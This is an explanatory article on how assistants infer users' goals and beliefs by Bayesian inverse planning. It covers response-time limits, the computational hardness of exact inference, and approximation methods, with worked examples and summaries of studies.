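# The computational cost of inferring users' beliefs and goals in interactive assistants

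## What an assistant infers about its user, and how fast it must answer

Interactive assistants are programs and robots that work alongside a person, such as chatbots, coding agents that edit files on request, voice systems and household robots. People rarely say everything they want, so the assistant has to infer the rest from what they say and do, quickly enough for its help to be useful. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have a fairly standard way of expressing this inference as a probability calculation, but the full calculation often takes longer than the user can wait. Designers therefore shorten it, though every way of doing so sacrifices something.

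### One request, three possible goals

A programmer asks a coding assistant to delete the folder that holds a project's installed packages, the ready-made software the project depends on. What the assistant should do next depends on the programmer's reason, which isn't clear from the request. If the programmer wants to reinstall a broken package (goal A), the assistant should fetch a fresh copy after deleting the folder. If the programmer wants to free disk space (goal B), a fresh copy would take up that space again. If the programmer is abandoning the project (goal C), the assistant could delete other leftovers too.

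Here, a mental state means anything the assistant infers about the user, mainly what the user wants and believes. Theory of mind is the ability to infer mental states from behaviour and use them to predict behaviour. Inverse planning is one method for inferring them. It starts with a model of how a roughly rational planner would act given each possible goal and belief, then works backwards from the observed actions to find which goals and beliefs would have led to them.

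Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the method as Bayes' rule applied to goals:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the evidence. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the user has that goal. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results for all the goals sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence.

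The likelihood has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is the softmax rule:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

An action's value is how well it serves the goal, minus its costs. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. When two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one with probability 0.73 if β is 1, 0.88 if β is 2, and more than 0.99 if β is 5.

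People seem to reason about each other in much this way. In the first experiment by Baker and colleagues, 16 participants watched a dot travel through simple mazes and rated which of three lettered goals it was heading for. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants lowered their rating for the goal just beyond the gap, since a dot heading there would have gone through. The best-fitting model reproduced such judgments closely, with a β of 2.0 and a 0.25 chance that the dot changed its goal after any step. These mazes are much simpler than the work a programmer does in an afternoon.

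The numbers in the folder example are invented, but the arithmetic is real. Suppose that past requests in similar projects suggest priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for goals A, B and C. A user with a broken package would more often ask for a reinstall directly, so the delete request has a likelihood of only 0.2 under goal A, compared with 0.6 under B and C.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
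|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reinstall a broken package | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B: free disk space | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| C: abandon the project | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The products sum to 0.40, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. One request has turned the favourite into the outsider.

How far it does so depends heavily on β. If the programmer has just one alternative to the delete request and β is 1, a likelihood of 0.2 means that deletion is worth about 1.4 units less than the alternative to someone with goal A, and 0.6 means that it is worth about 0.4 more to someone with goal B or C. If β doubles to 2 and those values stay the same, the likelihoods become 0.06 and 0.69, and the posterior moves to 0.08, 0.55 and 0.37. The assistant has now nearly ruled out reinstalling because it assumed a more careful programmer, even though the programmer did nothing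 different.

In the table's posterior, goal B has probability 0.45, and A and C together have 0.55. An assistant that kept only its top guess would treat the programmer as short of disk space, and would be wrong more often than right. If it also emptied the shared download cache, a programmer with goal A would have to download everything again. Keeping only the label "B" discards whether its probability was 0.45 or 0.99, though the sensible next action is quite different in the two cases.

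Some experimental evidence suggests that an assistant helps more when it considers several possible goals. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to guide a helper that watches a simulated person do household tasks and fetches things for them. The helper sped the tasks up by 19.1% when it used several weighted hypotheses about the person's goal, and by 10.3% when it used only one. The single-hypothesis version also used about a third less computation, which may explain some of the difference.

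### Why beliefs make it harder

Users' mistaken beliefs make their goals harder to infer. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who gets an error because Python cannot find a package, concludes that the package is missing, and asks for a reinstall. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment that doesn't have access to it. The request makes sense given what the programmer believes, but carrying it out would not fix the error.

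In a set of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of user instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. The coding agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% figure suggests that an assistant cannot assume by default that the user understands the situation correctly. It does not measure how often users held false beliefs, because many incomplete instructions are just short.

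The 2009 maze models avoided the issue by assuming that the agent could see everything, which makes its beliefs match the world. Without that assumption the unknown is a pair:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

A variation on the folder case shows why an assistant should infer beliefs and goals together. In this version the folder is tiny, so deleting it frees almost no space. If the assistant assumes that the programmer knows this, the request is an odd way to pursue goal B, and its likelihood under B might drop from 0.6 to 0.1. The posterior becomes 0.40 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.48 for C, which makes abandoning the project the most likely goal. If there is instead an even chance that the programmer wrongly thinks the folder is large, and that belief makes no difference under A or C, the likelihood under B is the average of 0.6 and 0.1, or 0.35. The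 posterior is then 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37, close to a three-way tie. The same calculation raises the probability that the programmer is mistaken about the size from 0.50 to 0.62. Because the request is evidence about both the belief and the goal, an assistant that settles one before considering the other loses some of that evidence.

Exact calculation starts to get difficult because each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations to score. Three possible goals and one such belief make 6 combinations, but with ten beliefs there are 3,072.

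### How long the assistant has

The latency budget is the time an assistant has to infer and respond before its help is no longer useful. It differs by a factor of about a thousand between a robot arm and a chat window.

Speech has the strictest social conventions about response time. A comparison of ten languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), found that speakers of all ten leave only short silences between turns, and that each language's average gap is within 250 milliseconds (ms) of the overall mean. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives that mean as 208 ms, with language averages ranging from about 7 ms for Japanese to 469 ms for Danish. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found a mean of 59 ms. Levinson and Torreira (2015) argued in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications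 for processing models of language* that people must begin planning a reply while the other person is still talking, because preparing even one word takes over 600 ms. They also noted that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to go with unwelcome answers, so a slow reply can mislead the listener as well as annoy them.

People accept longer delays from machines than the 200 ms typical of human conversation, but only up to a point. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 people talk to virtual-reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants rated the characters less prompt at each longer delay, and engagement dropped between 4 and 6.5 seconds. When asked for their least favourite character, 33 of the 54 named one of the slowest, compared with 18 expected by chance.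 The equipment could not reply much faster than 1.5 seconds, so the experiment could not test whether people would prefer a delay of 200 ms.

An assistant can use only part of those few seconds to make inferences about its user. Spoken systems usually wait for 500 to 1,000 ms of silence before they take a turn, according to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025). Speech recognition, generation of the language model's first words, speech synthesis and playback all take up some of the same few seconds, as the breakdown in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) shows. A model that finishes reasoning before it speaks can take far too long. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) reports 12.82 seconds of silence from such a model on spoken mathematics questions.

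Users tolerate far longer delays in typed chat. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chat assistant whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay had no significant effect on how many prompts they sent. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). Participants did notice the longer waits, with 83% reporting a delay at 20 seconds in the tasks that asked for advice, compared with 24% at 2 seconds.

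Those participants were doing paid tasks with the chat controls locked during each wait, so the result probably makes slow systems look better than they are. In the benchmark from *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025), two commercial chat models showed their first text after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds when they streamed their replies. That still seems to leave several seconds for inferring why a user wants a folder deleted.

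The physics of movement, rather than social convention, sets a robot's time limit. A robot arm that takes commands 50 times a second needs a new one every 20 ms. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that one widely used model takes 76 ms to generate its actions on a high-end graphics card, before any network delay, and *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 300 ms for models of this type. The standard solution is to generate a chunk of half a second to two seconds of movement at once, and to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one.

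Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, tested how well such schemes handle delay by adding 100 or 200 ms to the response time of a two-armed robot doing tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle. When the robot paused between chunks of movement, it got steadily slower as the delay grew. When it averaged overlapping chunks, it shook so badly that its protective stop triggered. Their own method, which keeps the movements already bound to happen and fits the new chunk to them, showed no loss of performance at either delay.

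These times are for producing movements. A robot doesn't need to reconsider its user's goal every 20 ms, and once per chunk may be enough. However, the robot doesn't take in new observations during a chunk, so if the person reaches for a different cup, it keeps acting on its old guess until the next chunk begins. An assistant that acts unasked must also infer the user's goal while there is still work left to help with. Recognising that someone is laying the table doesn't help once they have fetched all the plates.

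### Three approaches and three kinds of cost

Whether an assistant can finish an inference in time depends a good deal on when it does the computing. Exact inference scores every hypothesis in the model, as in the folder table. Sampling-based inference scores a limited number of weighted hypotheses, called particles, drawn from a proposal distribution. Amortized inference trains a network in advance, so each later inference takes a single pass that requires little computation.

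Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured three computational costs separately in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Start-up cost is the time before the first inference, and cost per step is the time each new observation adds. Total computation is all the work the program has done by the end. They measured it by counting the states visited, meaning the situations examined during planning, so that the total would not depend on the computer's speed.

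One of their tests shows that a method can be faster at each step and still take longer overall. The program watches an agent stack lettered blocks and infers which of five words the agent is spelling. A baseline that planned for every word in advance, then computed the posterior exactly, took 687 seconds to start and 0.27 seconds per step. Their sampling method took 20.8 seconds to start and 2.46 seconds per step, and it visited about 2,500 states, compared with the baseline's 250,000. The baseline was about nine times as fast at each step, but it would have needed roughly 300 steps to catch up on total time, and the episodes lasted about a dozen steps, judging by the averages.

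If an assistant can finish its start-up computation before the user is waiting, only the computation for each step has to fit within the latency limit. For a trained network, the start-up computation is mostly training, which the developer does once for all users. A method that plans in advance can do this computation early only if the candidate goals and the situation are known beforehand. They are not known when a coding assistant has just opened an unfamiliar project, so the start-up computation has to happen while the user waits. Total computation also matters because it largely determines how much the assistant costs to run.

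### Measuring what a short cut loses

Speed is easy to measure. To measure what an assistant gave up for it takes two further quantities, and they answer different questions.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration error is computed by grouping the occasions on which the assistant stated about the same probability, finding the gap between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If an assistant gives its top guess a probability of 0.9 on a hundred occasions and is right on seventy, the error for that group is 0.20. A well-calibrated assistant can still be useless. An assistant that ignored every request and always gave three possible goals probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated if those were the goals' true frequencies.

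KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. For an exact posterior P and an approximation Q, it is the sum over goals of P × ln(P/Q). If the exact answer for the folder request is 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30, and a fast method returns 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.63. With P and Q swapped it is 0.45, so the direction needs to be stated. If the fast method gives goal A a probability of zero, the divergence from P to Q is infinite. This reflects how serious the error is, because under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

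KL divergence, used this way, compares the assistant's answer with the exact posterior of some model, while calibration compares it with what users turn out to want. An assistant can therefore have a KL divergence of zero and still be poorly calibrated if its model is misspecified, meaning that the assumed user differs from the real one. For example, if the programmer's choices fit a β of 1 but the assistant assumes 2, it will put the chance of a reinstall at 0.08 instead of the correct 0.25, even if it calculates everything exactly.

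## Why exact inference becomes expensive

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that exact inference takes on the order of G × B × T operations for G possible goals and T observed steps. At each step, an observer has to work out what a person with each goal would do next, using at most B search iterations per goal. Without that cap, planning for even one goal can take too long, so the estimate already assumes that people put limited effort into planning.

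Doubling any of the three quantities only doubles the computation, but G can get very large. The newer version of the block-stacking task drops the fixed list of five words, and its 9 to 11 blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. With the budget of 100 iterations and a hypothetical 12-step episode, five candidate words would require 6,000 iterations and 800 would require 960,000.

The number of possibilities grows even faster when a user can have several goals at once. Suppose a programmer who deletes a package folder may have any mix of n separate goals, such as freeing space, changing a version or speeding up a backup. Each goal is present or absent, so there are 2ⁿ combinations. With the same B and T, a computer that performs a million search iterations a second would take 1.2 seconds to score every combination of 10 goals, 21 minutes for 20 and 15 days for 30.

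### Why a cleverer algorithm doesn't solve it

A problem with a huge number of possible combinations is not necessarily hard. A computer can sort a thousand names without trying every possible order, and perhaps some algorithm could find the best combination of goals without scoring every combination.

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows like a fixed power of the input size n. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, grows much faster. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference with a computer that takes 100,000 steps a second. At n = 50, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes in 25 milliseconds, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 130,312 days, or about 357 years. A computer ten thousand times as fast would finish the exponential algorithm in 13 days, but increasing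 n to 64 would more than cancel the gain.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it takes a long time to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all NP problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is to show that any case of a known NP-hard problem can be quickly rewritten as a case of it.

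Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues did this in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* for inverse planning when a person may have several goals at once. They started from a logic problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

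In the construction, each variable in the formula becomes a goal that the person either has or lacks. Each clause becomes an action, which the person takes with probability 1 if their goals satisfy the clause and 0 if they don't. A chain of world states links the clauses, with each state true only if the previous state and the latest action are both true. The observer sees that every action and state is true and has to find the most probable combination of goals.

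Their example has two clauses:

(G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃) and (G₃ or G₄ or not G₅)

Five goals make 32 combinations. The first action rules out the four in which the person lacks goal 1 but has goals 2 and 3. The second rules out the four in which the person lacks goals 3 and 4 but has goal 5. The two groups don't overlap, because the person has goal 3 in the first and lacks it in the second, so 24 combinations remain. If all 32 were equally likely beforehand, each of the 24 has a posterior probability of 1/24 and the other eight have zero. A method that returns a most probable combination therefore finds a way to satisfy the formula.

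A logical formula with two clauses is easy to solve by hand, but no known method is fast for every formula with hundreds of clauses. A fast method for inferring several goals would also solve all of these formulas quickly. Real users don't behave like logical clauses, however. If P ≠ NP, as is generally believed, the proof rules out only an algorithm that is both exact and fast for every possible user.

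### Which restrictions make it fast again

The next step is to find which features of the problem make the running time grow so quickly. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f may grow exponentially or worse. Such an algorithm can handle large inputs as long as k stays small. For example, if it takes 2ᵏ × n steps and n is 1,000, it needs 8,000 steps when k = 3 and about a trillion when k = 30.

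Blokpoel and colleagues proved that inference is easy in the models Baker and colleagues tested on their mazes, whether the model assumes a single fixed goal, a goal that can change over time, or an overall goal with changing subgoals. It is easy because these models have low treewidth, a measure of how many variables an algorithm must consider together. With a single fixed goal, the algorithm can consider just four variables at each step: the current state, the action, the next state and the goal. In a thesis, Blokpoel (2010) puts the treewidth of the three models at no more than 3, 4 and 5, respectively.

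Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* puts the number of operations needed to find the best explanation at roughly vʷ × n, where v is the number of values each variable can take, w is the treewidth and n is the number of variables. With yes-or-no variables, that is 8 operations per variable at a treewidth of 3 and about a billion at a treewidth of 30. Treewidth has remained a deciding factor in the running time of every exact algorithm developed since the late 1980s, according to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022), and the dependence may be unavoidable.

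Treewidth rises when several simultaneous goals influence the same actions, and Blokpoel and colleagues found that many plausible restrictions don't make inference easier. The problem remains hard when every variable has only two values. It also remains hard with a single observed action, because one action could encode the whole formula if its probabilities come from a compact rule (a full table for 30 goals would have a billion rows). A long series of observations doesn't guarantee an easier problem, since the extra actions may be unrelated to the person's goals. Limiting the number of simultaneous goals does help, however long the sequence of actions.

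All these results assume that each variable has a bounded number of values. Without that limit, one could combine 20 yes-or-no aims into a single goal variable with 1,048,576 values, but this would not reduce the computation. The block-stacking task is a mild example. It has one goal variable, so the computation grows only linearly, but that variable has up to 800 values.

The easy cases also require the observer to see every relevant action and state. *Intentional communication*, by van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, calls this unlikely in many real situations. For example, a coding assistant can't see the forum post its user has just read in another window, or the user's beliefs. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2004) shows that finding the best explanation without fixing the values of other hidden variables is complete for the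 class NP^PP. Such problems combine a search over explanations with a count over everything hidden, and computer scientists believe they are harder than those in NP. An assistant faces a problem of this form when it infers the user's most likely goal without settling what the user believes.

### Whether ambiguous users cost more

Blokpoel and colleagues list one more easy case, in which a single explanation has a high probability. Blokpoel illustrates it with a mother who watches her son search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. Of the six combinations of how hungry he is and whether he wants something sweet, "a little hungry and wants something sweet" has probability 0.6, and the next most probable has 0.3. If such cases are fast and cases with many similarly probable explanations are slow, then the users who are hardest to read also require the most computation, and an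 assistant would be most likely to run out of time on them.

When one combination of values has a high probability, an algorithm can search for it by building up combinations one variable at a time and dropping any whose probability falls below a threshold q. Since the probabilities at each stage can't sum to more than one, at most 1/q partial combinations survive, which means at most one if q is 0.6 and at most twenty if q is 0.05.

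However, this search can track only the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Converting that product to a posterior requires dividing by the total over all combinations, which is the sum the search is meant to avoid. In the folder example, the best product was 0.18 and its posterior was 0.45. The difference tends to grow with each action. If the true goal gives each of 12 observed actions a probability of 0.6, their combined likelihood is about 0.002, even when no other goal fits them at all.

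A high posterior alone can't guarantee a fast search. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, cite a proof that finding a combination with a posterior of at least q is NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1. If a high posterior were enough to make the search fast, one could solve this problem too by running the fast method up to its time limit. The guarantee therefore covers a user who pursues an expected combination of goals in an expected way, but not a user whose strange actions have only one possible explanation.

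Ambiguous requests also take little computation to interpret when there are few hypotheses. The folder request did not clearly favor one hypothesis, yet the calculation took only three multiplications. Interpreting ambiguous requests takes much more computation when there are also too many combinations to list and no good way to discard most of them early. As Blokpoel notes, experiments are needed to find out whether people themselves infer goals more slowly in ambiguous cases.

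### Why settling for a good guess is not enough

An assistant rarely needs the exact posterior, but accepting a rough answer does not, in general, make the computation easy. Kwisthout and colleagues point out that finding a combination whose probability is merely close to the maximum is also NP-hard. The two-clause example helps to explain why. Every combination has either zero probability or a posterior of 1/24, so any answer with a nonzero probability satisfies the formula. A method guaranteed to come within even a factor of a thousand of the best answer would still have to solve the logic problem.

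Part of the difficulty is that "approximate" can mean several things. Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish an answer that is almost as probable as the best one, an answer that resembles the best one, and an answer that is very likely to be the best one. An assistant may behave quite differently depending on which of these it uses. Suppose the most probable reading of a request, at 0.30, is that the user wants to free space and keep the project. Another reading, at 0.29, is that the user wants to abandon the project, and acting on it could delete the user's work. A reading can also be right about nine of a user's ten aims and still be very improbable, if the tenth contradicts something the user did.

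Sampling is usually used to find an answer that is very likely to be the best. Kwisthout and van Rooij analyse a method that picks random settings for the hidden variables, finds the best explanation under each setting, and takes a majority vote. The number of samples it needs depends on the size of the majority. With two possible explanations, a standard bound gives about 10 samples for 95% confidence if 90% of the settings lead to the same one, but about 15,000 if only 51% do. In the worst case, adding hidden variables narrows the majority so quickly that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

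The paper shows that the method becomes feasible when the treewidth is low, each variable has few values, and the hidden variables seldom change which explanation is best. Computing the same majority answer exactly remains intractable under these conditions, so the method's feasibility depends on approximation. The paper offers only indirect evidence that human beliefs have this structure.

This is consistent with the good performance of many sampling programs, including the open-ended goal sampler described in a later section. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that such programs run fast on inputs that happen to have helpful structure. A designer who relies on one should therefore be able to name that structure and check that inputs from the assistant's users have it.

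### When the user reasons about the assistant

People choose their words partly by predicting how the listener will interpret them, which the analysis so far has left out. An assistant that accounts for this has to simulate a user who is simulating the assistant.

Suppose a user has one of 3 possible goals and can make one of 4 possible requests. An assistant that takes the request at face value computes 3 scores, one for each goal. If the user chose the request by predicting a face-value reading, the assistant must work out how the user would have compared all 4 requests under each of the 3 goals. Each request in each comparison requires another reading with 3 scores, for a total of 3 × 4 × 3 = 36. Each further level of this reasoning multiplies the count by 12.

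| What the assistant assumes about the user | Scores with 3 goals and 4 requests | Scores with 10 goals and 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the assistant | 3 | 10 |
| Predicts a face-value reading | 36 | 1,000 |
| Predicts an assistant that expects this | 432 | 100,000 |
| One level further | 5,184 | 10,000,000 |

Much of this computation is repeated. There are only 12 pairs of goal and request, so the assistant can store a 12-cell table for each level and use it to compute the next one. Each extra level then adds a fixed amount of computation instead of multiplying the total. This works if there are few enough requests to list. If the user can choose among 4 actions at each of 10 steps, there are more than a million possible sequences, which makes the table itself hard to build. One way to avoid building it is to use networks trained for nested reasoning, which a later section covers.

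Van Rooij and colleagues modelled a sender who picks actions that serve some ordinary goals and also lead a receiver to infer certain other goals. They proved that the sender's problem is intractable in general, even when there are few goals of both types. It becomes tractable if the action sequences are also short, because the sender can then try each sequence on a simulated receiver.

The receiver also has trouble, even when the message is clear. In one of the paper's examples, a driver signals to another at night that his lights are off, while also trying to drive safely and stay on route. The other driver has to interpret the signal against every combination of ordinary goals that might have affected the driving, so a clear signal guarantees a fast inference only if those goals are few. Similarly, a programmer's request to an assistant states one aim but omits a deadline, a budget and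 a manager's preferences.

van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, studied beliefs with a tool called dynamic epistemic logic. It represents a situation as a set of possible worlds, with links that record which worlds each person considers possible. When something happens, the observer pairs each world with each event that could have occurred in it, and the pairs become the new set of worlds. The problem is to decide whether a statement such as "Ann believes that Bob believes the shop is open" is true after a series of such updates.

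This problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also includes harder problems.

Exact inference about beliefs has been proved NP-hard even for statements about what one person believes, with no nesting such as "I think that you think that I think". This contradicts many cognitive scientists' assumption that the difficulty comes from the depth of nesting. Of the seven features that van de Pol and colleagues examined, the only combination they showed to be sufficient for fast inference was few possible events per update and few updates. With e possible events per update, u updates can multiply the number of worlds by eᵘ. With four possible events, 5 updates can multiply the worlds by 1,024, and 20 updates by about a trillion.

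This logic has no probabilities or goals, so the results don't transfer directly to inverse planning, but they are consistent with the table-storing argument above. Once the observer has a complete set of possibilities, checking a nested statement takes fairly little computation, and the total depends mainly on the number of possibilities. Every event that an assistant's user may or may not have noticed adds to that number. An assistant that tracks what its user knows over a long session could therefore have too many possibilities to check, even if it never considers what the user thinks of it.

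### Whether social conventions keep the hard cases rare

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, which may rarely occur. People routinely infer one another's goals quickly, which suggests that everyday behaviour has some structure that makes this possible. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that culture supplies this structure through what he calls mindshaping, in which people imitate, teach and correct each other until their behaviour becomes uniform enough to interpret easily.

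Zeppi and Blokpoel tested the argument by translating it into restrictions on the inverse planning model. Rituals might limit how many actions an observer needs to see, and shared customs might limit which actions are available. Habits might keep people to a few goals at a time, while teaching and norms might make it clearer which action goes with which goal. They then used proofs that Blokpoel and colleagues published in 2013 to identify which combinations of restrictions make the inference tractable.

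| Restrictions that hold together | Is exact inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few simultaneous goals | No |
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few values per goal | No |
| Few simultaneous goals, few values per goal | Yes |
| One highly probable explanation, few values per goal | Yes |

Restricting what people do isn't enough to make inference tractable, because both of the tractable combinations require each goal to have few possible values. Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known social mechanism that produces this. People in a culture share most of their goals, but the shared set may still be enormous. They suggest that an undiscovered convention might narrow the options, or that people might select the relevant goals by some other mental process, though selecting what is relevant is itself a notoriously difficult problem.

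The reply therefore shows that everyday inference could be easy under the right conditions. It doesn't show that those conditions are common, since the analysis includes no data on how many goals people pursue at once or how many values those goals have. An assistant's designer, however, can impose the missing restriction directly instead of relying on culture to provide it. For example, an airline's rebooking assistant can work from a list of a dozen reasons for changing a flight, which keeps the number of values small, but the model then can't represent a passenger whose reason isn't on the list.

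## The case for exact inference over a small explicit model

Supporters of exact inference accept a short list of hypotheses so that they can check the answer. A designer specifies the possible goals, their priors and a rule for the likelihoods, and a program scores every goal. The posterior is correct given the model, and people can trace which actions raised or lowered each goal's probability, as in the folder table. Because the program doesn't sample at random, the same evidence always produces the same probabilities, which change only when the user says or does something new.

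Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* (2024) proposes building assistants on inverse planning so that they can help even while the user's goal is uncertain. Zhi-Xuan also presented the approach in *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2026), a talk in a seminar series on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

### Evidence from the maze experiments

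The original evidence comes from research on how people interpret each other. In three experiments with dots moving through mazes, Baker and colleagues compared four accounts of how observers infer a dot's goal. In the three accounts that Blokpoel and colleagues later analysed, the dot has one fixed goal, a goal that can change, or a subgoal on the way. The fourth is a shortcut in which observers ignore the dot's earlier movements and assume it is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

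In the first experiment, participants rated the dot's current goal in 99 clips. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated the dot's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths to the same endpoint, then judged which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting place. The table gives each account's correlation with the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

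| Account | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal can include a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut does nearly as well as the best account in the first experiment because most paths point to one goal throughout. It fails when the latest moves are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not. In some clips with a gap in the wall, the dot's last few steps fit goals A and B equally well. Participants still rated A almost twice as likely as B because of the dot's earlier detour, while the shortcut's ratings for the two were about equal.

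No single account best matches participants' judgments in all three experiments. Participants seem to have considered subgoals when a dot repeatedly detoured through the same spot, and changes of mind when it turned back. An assistant would therefore need to consider the right kinds of goals as well as calculate correctly. The experiments also measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about other people's goals, and Baker and colleagues note that people may be unusually rational when finding their way through a space.

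### Making the planning cheap enough

With a short list of goals, most of the computation goes into planning. In a small maze, the program can do this planning in advance. Baker and colleagues used dynamic programming, which works out the value of every move from every position. A maze of 17 by 9 squares has at most 153 positions with nine possible moves each, so three goals need about 4,100 values. Once the program has stored them, processing each new step takes three look-ups and three multiplications. This approach is impractical for larger problems. In the block-stacking task, planning for all five words in advance took more than 11 minutes.

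Another solution is to use existing planning software. A general-purpose planner takes a description of the available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Earlier programs for recognising plans mostly relied on handwritten libraries of the plans people might follow. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. Its method keeps a goal as a candidate only if an optimal plan for that goal includes the observed actions. This assumes a perfectly rational person, so one wasted step can eliminate the true goal.

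The next year, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, relaxed that assumption. The new method runs the planner twice for each goal, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is:

P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

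In their example, a walker on an 11-by-11 grid wanders towards one of six goals. Straight steps have length 1 and diagonal steps have length √2. The 2009 method would reject all six goals, including the true one, because the path isn't the shortest route to any of them. The newer method ranks them. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C. With β at 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so if the priors are equal, C is more than seven times as probable as A.

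The planner's speed then determines whether the method is practical. Ramírez and Geffner compared an optimal planner, which always finds the best possible plan, with a fast one that stops at the first plan it finds. The table gives average times per problem when the program was given half of the person's actions. The last column gives the share of problems in which the fast planner ranked the true goal first or tied for first, which the optimal planner did in every problem.

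| Task | Possible goals | Optimal planner | Fast planner | True goal ranked top by fast planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus activities | 2 | 1.1 s | 0.8 s | 80% |
| Kitchen activities | 3 | 219 s | 0.7 s | 100% |
| Grid navigation | 7.5 (average) | 203 s | 9.2 s | 100% |
| Deliveries | 10 | 813 s | 5.4 s | 100% |
| Computer intrusion | 15 | 104 s | 4.4 s | 100% |
| Stacking lettered blocks | 20 | 1,423 s | 53 s | 54% |

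The time depends on how hard each plan is to find, as well as on the number of goals. Three kitchen goals took the optimal planner twice as long as 15 intrusion goals because the kitchen plans were harder to find. These times come from 2010 hardware, and a designer could run the calls for different goals in parallel. Even so, block stacking took about 36 seconds per call, far longer than the few seconds a chat user will wait.

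The method also relies on approximate likelihoods, even though its sum over goals is exact. It compares only one optimal plan of each type, so it doesn't account for how many equally good plans a person could have chosen. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, the likelihood should be about 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5.

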